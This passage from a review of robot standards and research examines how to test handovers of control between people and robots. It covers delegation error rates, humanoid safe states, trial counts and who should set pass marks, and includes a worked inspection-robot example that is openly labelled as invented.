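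The *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), from the standards organisation ASTM International and the government agency Enterprise Singapore, examines gaps in existing standards. It draws on a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. It concludes that even the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 mainly addresses pre-programmed robots and doesn't account for robots with vision-language-action models that keep learning after deployment. For stricter rules on interaction in hospitals and similar settings, it points to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

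The white paper calls for new standards that define how a robot should move to a safe state after an anomaly, how to test human-robot interaction and how to recheck a robot after an update. It also recommends certifying robots for particular settings, such as hospital wards or loading docks, much as the T0 to T5 scale grades them. It reports that an AI policy with 95% accuracy in a laboratory often falls to 60% accuracy in the field, but cites no study for those figures.

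Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council advises employers to train workers in manual intervention and brief them on whether each emergency stop halts a zone, a subsystem or the whole system. It also advises putting this information on a sign at each stop. Workers need to know what ISO/IEC calls the span of control, the set of control points they can use for a particular purpose. A tester could check this knowledge by asking a worker what a button will stop, then pressing it.

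ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also recognise that supervisors of several machines may lose situation awareness, trust the machines too much or override them without good reason, but they say little about how to measure these problems. They propose standard tests of task time and of reductions in mental workload, using benchmarks such as BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household activities. The simulation can measure how long a robot takes to finish a task, but it can't measure a supervisor's workload because it doesn't include a supervisor.

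Singapore's autonomous shuttles show how a standard can govern a much larger transfer of control. Shuttles in the Punggol district carry human safety operators until the vehicles comply with TR 68, a set of national standards that covers driving behaviour, functional safety, cybersecurity and data formats. The software then takes full control. Passengers don't make that decision, so they need a way to find out that it has happened and whom to contact if the shuttle stops.

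### Humanoids that fall when they stop

The assumption that stopping a machine makes it safe may not hold for humanoid robots, because they have to keep balancing as they walk. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of an IEEE study group, which counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, averaging 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. If a walking humanoid fails completely, it is likely to fall and could trap a child, an older person or a pet underneath.

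Most existing robot standards were written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. A button that cuts motor power can stop such a machine safely, but it can make a humanoid collapse onto the person who pressed it. A standard for humanoids would have to define the safe state in more detail, for example as kneeling with both hands empty, and specify how long the robot may take to reach it.

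Balance also limits how much control a person can take back from a two-legged robot. Nobody can keep the robot upright with a joypad, so its software has to keep balancing while the person decides where it walks or what it holds. The person needs to know which functions they control, because someone who believes they have full control may blame themselves for a stumble or push the joypad harder when the software is trying to recover.

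Prather and Keller identify stability as the most urgent problem for new standards, along with classification and human-robot interaction. They warn that a lifelike body encourages overtrust because people expect more intelligence and emotional understanding than the robot has. A tester could examine this by running the same software in a humanoid body and a plain one and comparing how readily people hand over control.

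The study group's proposals are recommendations, not finished requirements. It suggests that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds, with all three developed together. This division could work well for falls, where engineers can agree on a test push, a measurement and a limit. It is riskier for control transfer, because a threshold for take-over time means little without the task and level of distraction used to set it. Separate committees could easily settle the threshold and the test conditions at different times.

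### How the requirements compare

| Document | Phases of a transfer it covers | Do people take part in a test? | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Release and return | The preview describes no test with people | None in the preview |
| IEEE 7001, 2021 draft | The decision to hand over, robot control, and investigation afterwards | No; an assessor checks for the required property | Yes, at each defined level, but only for whether the property is present |
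| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The decision, robot control and return | Not specified | No; providers must set suitable thresholds under Article 9 |
| ISO 10218 and the Machinery Regulation, rules on modes and supervision | Release, robot control and return | The rules set conditions for the machine | Yes for some features, such as the speed limit; none for the person's response |
| IEEE humanoid study | Mainly robot control | A matter for future standards | No |
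| ASTM and Enterprise Singapore white paper | Robot control and return | It calls for tests of human-robot interaction but gives no procedure | No |

None of these documents both includes a test with people and sets a pass mark for their performance. UN Regulation 157 does set a numerical limit for the return of control, but it applies to what the car may do, not to how quickly the driver must respond.

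Coverage of what the person understands is weakest at the point where they release control. The machinery rules require a selector to show clearly which mode it is in, and the IEEE draft allows a manual or a simulation to explain how the robot behaves. A manufacturer could provide all of these without checking whether someone who has just pressed the button knows what the robot will do next.

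## Putting together a common test: proposals and a worked example

No existing standard combines a test with people and a pass mark for their performance, so a tester has to turn to research proposals. Researchers have tried one of the closest proposals, a method for firefighting robots, in a simulation. Two others appeared in October 2026 and have not been tested. One is a way of logging each transfer of control, and the other is a position paper on the evidence needed to support a claim of trustworthiness.

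### Measuring control over a firefighting robot

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, tried to measure whether a person has meaningful control over a robot that searches a burning building. The robot makes routine decisions itself and leaves morally sensitive ones to its operator, such as whether to send firefighters in. The operator can take any decision back from the robot. The dangerous case is a sensitive decision that the robot mistakes for a routine one. Each such case counts as a hit if the operator steps in and a miss if not, and the hit rate is the share that are hits.

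Verhagen and colleagues put six deliberately provocative statements to five experts in an online discussion and built their method from the answers. It adapts an earlier scoring scheme, the cascade approach, which rates how well a robot's actions trace back to a person:

1. The tester scores how much operational control the person and the robot each exert, and keeps the higher score.
2. To score the operator's involvement, the tester pauses the simulation at random moments and asks about the situation.
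3. More questions during the pauses show how well the operator understands the robot. The hit rate, together with the share of interventions that were necessary, shows how well the operator can interact with it. The lower of the two scores counts.
4. An interview afterwards shows whether the operator understands their moral responsibility. The tester also checks how many outcomes followed firefighting guidelines.

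After each step, the running score is the lower of the new score and the previous running score, so one weak step limits the final result. Verhagen and colleagues compare an overloaded operator, whose running scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, with an inexperienced one, whose scores are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator finishes with the lower score but may be easier to help, because their only problem may be interacting with the robot, which fewer messages could fix. The inexperienced operator may be weak in several areas. A tester therefore needs to publish the separate scores as well as the final one.

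In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) then tried the method on 72 people from their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised two virtual firefighting agents in simulated office buildings. One agent left 71% of decisions to the participant and the other left 19%. The control score was higher with the agent that left more decisions to participants. When the agents explained the possible consequences of a decision, participants took back more decisions, but the explanations had no reliable effect on the control score.

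Participants spent up to 15 minutes with each of two agents, one of which decided almost four times as much for itself as the other. Only 53% noticed a difference. A tester therefore can't assume that people know how much control they have given up.

The final score in this experiment was the lowest of five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Understanding of the agent was the lowest in 39% of cases, more often than any other measure. People may have understood the agents poorly, or the quiz may have been hard. This is a weakness in the scoring, because a tester could get a higher score for meaningful human control by writing easier questions, without changing the robot.

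The experiment also needed a standard for who should have made each decision. The researchers surveyed 54 people and set the cutoff at the level of moral sensitivity where the average person stopped feeling comfortable with a machine deciding. Navigation has a firmer standard, because researchers can check whether a robot got through a corridor.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) also describes TEAMS, a robot system for firefighters that proposes and explains its next destination while it drives there. This would suit a test of handovers because the operator has a specific plan to accept or refuse.

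### Logging what people do after they delegate

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose recording each episode of delegation as a trace with three parts:

$$\mathcal{D}_t = \langle s_t, o_t, r_t \rangle$$

Here $s_t$ is the scope of what the person hands over, $o_t$ is the checking they do afterwards, and $r_t$ is whether and how they recover control. The researchers would also record time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is, and the stakes. They have not yet implemented or validated the idea.

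The three parts should be read together. One operator might let the inspection robot cross a whole floor, but glance at the map every few seconds and pick up the joypad when the laser data get noisy. Another might hand over a single corridor and never check on the robot. Time in autonomy alone would make the second operator seem more careful, while the trace would show that the first supervises better.

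In the study behind the proposal, 56 students and other AI-literate people judged an AI's answers to questions about videos, across 392 trials. After each trial, they said whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it and check the result, or delegate fully. In 79% of the trials with high trust, they still chose to check or reject. This is good evidence that trust and delegation differ, but participants only said what they would do, and the AI was not embodied.

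The traces would also be harder to record for a robot. Chiatti and colleagues plan to reconstruct checking from clicks and edits, but a robot's operator mostly checks by looking. Panagopoulos and colleagues used a webcam to estimate attention from head angle, and this could record some of that looking. It would show only that the operator faced the screen, which is weaker evidence than a correct answer about what the robot was doing.

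### Risk, behaviour and expectations together

The position paper *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* argues that people should call a robot trustworthy only if there is evidence of three qualities, and it proposes measures for each. Physical risk must stay within limits that suit the task and the people present. People must be able to anticipate what the robot will do. Their expectations must also match its real abilities and limits.

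For physical risk, one measure is the margin left before contact becomes too forceful:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{F}{F_{\max}}$$

If a patient's limit is 50 newtons, a contact of 30 newtons leaves a margin of 0.4, and one of 60 newtons gives a margin of −0.2, which is a violation.

For anticipation, the paper proposes a score for how early a robot's movement reveals its goal. In a simplified form,

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,p_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

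where $p_t$ is the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal at time $t$, and the weights $w_t$ shrink over time so that early recognition counts for more. Take a robot heading for one of two doors, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 over four seconds. If observers' probabilities for the correct door are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the robot scores 0.63. If it turns toward the door a second sooner and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 1, it scores 0.77. This would be useful to a rescue worker who has to get out of the way.

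To measure expectations, testers would ask people to estimate a quantity such as the robot's success rate, then subtract the measured value from the estimate. They would report overestimates and underestimates separately and record how often people intervene or avoid the robot.

The paper recommends publishing a profile of these results instead of one score. This is sensible because a soft, gentle robot can still be unpredictable, and an average would hide this. But the measures mainly concern the period when the robot is already acting, and none covers whether a person knows that control has changed. The worked example, in which a humanoid hands a cup of water to a hospital patient, does not involve a transfer of control.

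### An illustrative test of the inspection robot

The following test combines parts of these proposals with methods from earlier experiments. Nobody has run it, and the results are invented for illustration.

The tester first has to establish what the robot can do without help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) offers a precedent in its 16 real search missions, some with operators and some with the robots alone. The teams with operators found more items and went longer between safety-related events. The tester would send the inspection robot through each corridor alone many times and keep only the corridors it almost always or almost never completes. The operators shouldn't watch, because operators in the search missions reported more trust in the robots after seeing them work alone.

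Twenty trained inspection workers then drive the robot through the site while also reading instruments. Five times during each worker's drive, the software offers to drive the next corridor, and the worker accepts or declines. Ten of the workers get one offer for a corridor the robot can't manage, and the other ten get two, so nobody can work out the right answer by counting. The robot can manage the corridor in 70 of the 100 offers. A safety operator elsewhere can stop the robot before it damages itself or hurts anyone.

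| Phase | Planned failure | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to hand over | The software offers to drive a corridor it can't manage | Over-delegation and under-delegation |
| Release | The software has lost its position and rejects the goal, so nobody is driving | Whether the worker knows who is driving five seconds later, and how long the robot goes without a controller |
| Robot control | Laser noise builds up slowly, without an alarm | How soon the worker notices, and whether they can say where the robot is and what it will do next |
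| Return of control | The robot asks for help with 5, 10 or 20 seconds to spare, or fails to ask | Times of the first look, first effective action and return to steady driving; unanswered requests; conflicts for control |

Workers who decline most offers would produce little data on the later phases, so that data would come mainly from workers who delegate freely. To avoid this, the tester should add runs in which the robot is already driving when the worker sits down. The tester should also not pause for questions during runs used to time the return of control, because a pause prompts the worker to pay attention.

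If every alarm called for a take-over, a worker who grabbed the joypad at each sound would get a perfect score. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), participants supervised two simulated ground vehicles. Sometimes a vehicle needed no intervention, sometimes participants could take over to drive faster, and sometimes they had to take over. The inspection test could avoid this problem by using the same mix and scoring unnecessary take-overs separately from missed ones.

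An interview at the end would establish why each serious error happened. A worker who missed the laser noise because three messages arrived at once needs an interface that shows fewer messages at a time, while one who saw it but didn't know what it meant needs training.

### Reading the delegation table

Suppose the 100 offers turn out like this:

| | Robot can manage | Robot can't manage | Total |
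|---|---|---|---|
| Worker hands over | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Worker keeps control | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two error rates are

$$\text{under-delegation} = \frac{7}{70} = 10\%, \qquad \text{over-delegation} = \frac{12}{30} = 40\%$$

The workers made the right decision 63 + 18 = 81 times, an overall accuracy of 81%. This figure does not show that they accepted two in five of the offers they should have refused. Someone who accepted every offer without looking would have been right 70 times.

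The overall figure also depends on how many difficult corridors the tester includes. With the same error rates, the workers would be right 88.5% of the time if the robot could manage 95 of the 100 corridors, and 69% of the time if it could manage only 30. A manufacturer could therefore improve the result by adding easy corridors. The mix doesn't directly change the two error rates, though people may behave differently once they learn that most offers are good.

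The 81% also doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. If a needless refusal wastes one minute and a bad handover leaves the robot stuck for 20, the seven refusals waste 7 minutes in total and the 12 bad handovers waste 240 minutes. Nearly all the lost time comes from over-delegation, even though there are only five more bad handovers than needless refusals.

In Verhagen and colleagues' terms, declining a bad offer resembles a hit, so the workers' hit rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. A test of trustworthiness should also count unnecessary interventions, because a crew that refuses every offer keeps full control but gains nothing from the robot's autonomy. Two of the experts in the 2024 discussion thought that such interventions mattered little for meaningful human control, and they may be right about control.

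The 40% is uncertain because it comes from only 30 offers. The 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 58%. The tester can conclude that over-delegation is a serious problem but can't tell whether it affects a quarter of bad offers or more than half.

### How many transfers are enough

A buyer may want to know how often a transfer fails altogether, for example by leaving nobody in control. If the tester sees no failures in $n$ independent transfers, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the value of $p$ for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

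$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty transfers without a failure give an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 transfers without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying software that learns by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, which requires about 45 episodes without a failure for a 5% bound.

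Each failure raises the number of transfers needed. At 95% confidence, establishing an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate takes 59 transfers with no failures, 93 with one and 124 with two. The tester should fix the number of transfers in advance or use a statistical method designed for stopping early. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to stop during a lucky run.

These figures assume that the transfers are independent, and transfers by the same person usually aren't. Someone who misses one alarm is more likely than others to miss the next. If $k$ people make $m$ transfers each, and results from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the data are worth about

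$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent transfers. With 20 people, five transfers each and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to 100/1.8, or about 56. A clean record over the 100 transfers would therefore support a bound of roughly 5%, not the 3% that the raw number suggests.

| Design | Transfers | Worth, with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 5 each | 100 | 56 |
| 20 people, 20 each | 400 | 83 |
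| 50 people, 2 each | 100 | 83 |
| 100 people, 1 each | 100 | 100 |

Recruiting more people helps much more than keeping the same people longer. At this correlation, 20 people can provide no more information about the failure rate than 100 independent transfers, however many transfers they make. But one transfer per person would show nothing about how people learn, so a tester who wants to measure both the failure rate and learning needs a large group for the first and a smaller group that returns repeatedly for the second.

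The robot's own runs can also depend on one another. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory work, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so a misplaced part can affect the next job. The paper recommends treating a whole run as the unit of analysis or allowing for the dependence. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) reports a robot success rate of 78.7%, with an interval from 65.1% to 88.0%, and acknowledges that the interval is optimistic because it treats attempts as independent. If the inspection robot pushes rubble aside, its next crossing could be easier, so the tester should put the rubble back.

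Robotics has no agreed minimum number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that ran 50 physical trials per task in each condition. The team chose that number without deriving it. Even if all 50 trials succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Fifty trials may be enough to compare two ways of picking up a mug, but they are weak evidence that a robot is safe beside a patient.

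Three thousand transfers would take 600 people at five each, or about 1,100 people after allowing for the correlation. Hardly any laboratory could afford that. However, much of the risk lies in the machine, which a script can test without any people. The script could press the mode button 3,000 times under different network delays and check each time that exactly one party controls the wheels afterwards. The tester could then use the human trials for what a script can't test, such as whether people notice that the robot has rejected their goal.

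### Different users, updated robots and the pass mark

Kraus, Babel and colleagues (2022) considered a general strategy for designing trustworthy robots unfeasible because robots, tasks and uses vary so much. *The trustworthy and acceptable HRI checklist (TA-HRI)* instead gives designers 60 topics with questions and recommendations. It isn't a test, but a common test has to deal with the same variety.

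Even the columns of the delegation table depend on the user. If a robot completes a corridor 80% of the time, handing over is a mistake for an expert who would complete it 99% of the time, but a good choice for a wheelchair user with a tremor who would complete it 60% of the time. A test that labels corridors only by the robot's ability would wrongly record the wheelchair user as over-delegating. The tester therefore needs to measure how well each person drives without the robot's help, which adds time and may tire the people who most need the robot.

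The stakes also differ between robots. An over-delegation rate of 40% might be tolerable during training for an inspection robot in an empty tunnel, but never for a wheelchair that could drive off a kerb.

Software updates can make a test result out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose an update enables the inspection robot to cross ten rubble-filled corridors that it couldn't manage before. The workers declined all ten offers when they took the test, and they would do so again because the rubble looks just as bad. The robot can now manage 80 corridors, and the workers keep control in 17 of them, so under-delegation rises from 10% to 21%. They still hand over control in 12 of the 20 corridors that remain too difficult, so over-delegation rises from 40% to 60%. Both error rates are worse even though the robot has improved and the workers behave as they did before, so the workers need new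 information about the robot.

Updates can also remove abilities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that training on new tasks can make a robot worse at old ones, and recommends retesting every capability that an update affects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against releasing an update just because it raises average benchmark performance, and suggests matching the retest to the change. Minor changes may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body, its physical powers, the hazards around it or its core behaviour may require a new evaluation. When evaluating transfers of control, a new rule for when the robot asks for help should count as a change in core behaviour, even if the robot drives as before.

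It's less clear who should decide what counts as passing. All the experts Verhagen and colleagues consulted opposed a minimum score for traceability. They wanted designers to aim for the highest possible score, and considered the scores too subjective for a cut-off. This is a good objection to a pass mark for traceability, but a weaker one to a limit on over-delegation, which testers can count, or on unanswered requests. A hospital must also eventually decide whether to use a robot, so without a published threshold, each buyer may just apply a private one.

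Developers already set thresholds for themselves. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for checking robot software before deployment, sets five requirements, including a grasp success rate of at least 92%, a drop rate of at most 3% and no collisions. The software must meet all five, so speed can't make up for collisions. But a no-collision requirement means little unless the number of runs is fixed. A robot that collides in 1% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a test of ten runs and only a 5% chance of passing one of 300.

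A manufacturer that sets its own pass mark after seeing the results has an incentive to set it low. It would be safer for a regulator or professional body in each field to set the limits beforehand, with advice from the people who will use the robot or work near it. Whoever sets the limits would have to decide how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one bad handover, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

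### One core protocol or several

One option is a single core protocol that every tester runs, whatever the robot. It could be quite small:

- the delegation table, with both error rates and the rules for deciding what the robot can manage
- the question "who is driving now?", asked shortly after control changes
- the full distribution of response times, including requests that nobody answered
- a time-stamped log of each transfer, with what the person did to supervise the robot and recover control
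- the software version, the participants' training and the number of people as well as transfers.

The case for a core is that it would make results comparable. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) complain that their field lacks requirements for effective research. Nobody can currently tell whether people over-delegate more to wheelchairs than to inspection robots. A core would also suit general-purpose humanoids, which may work in a warehouse one month and a hospital the next. Researchers could add the core's items to the reporting form that HRI researchers have already drafted.

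However, manufacturers may design for the items in the core and neglect the rest, and a question that suits a trained operator may confuse a person with dementia. The same question can also measure different things in different systems. "Who is driving now?" has a clear answer when a joypad button switches control, but not when a wheelchair blends its own steering with its user's.

The alternative is a separate protocol for each domain. Cars already have a well-developed procedure for timing take-overs. A hospital protocol could include patients who can't take control back and nurses who didn't start the robot. A protocol for inspection robots could include failing radio links and operators who supervise several machines. Each field could set pass marks that reflect its own dangers, as the proposal for the T0 to T5 scale anticipates.

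Separate protocols would take longer to write, and the fields with the least money would probably wait longest for theirs. Robots that work in more than one domain would need several tests. Researchers could also keep inventing slightly different measures of the same thing.

A common core with separate additions seems the better choice, provided the core standardizes what testers record and each domain sets its own tasks and pass marks. Verhagen's dissertation recommends something similar for research on human-machine teams, with shared study templates and testbeds built from interchangeable modules. Researchers could try this on a small scale by running the core on a wheelchair, a car and an inspection robot, each with two versions of its control software. If the core and the domain's own test give different results for which version people delegate to more appropriately, the core is missing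 something important for that domain.
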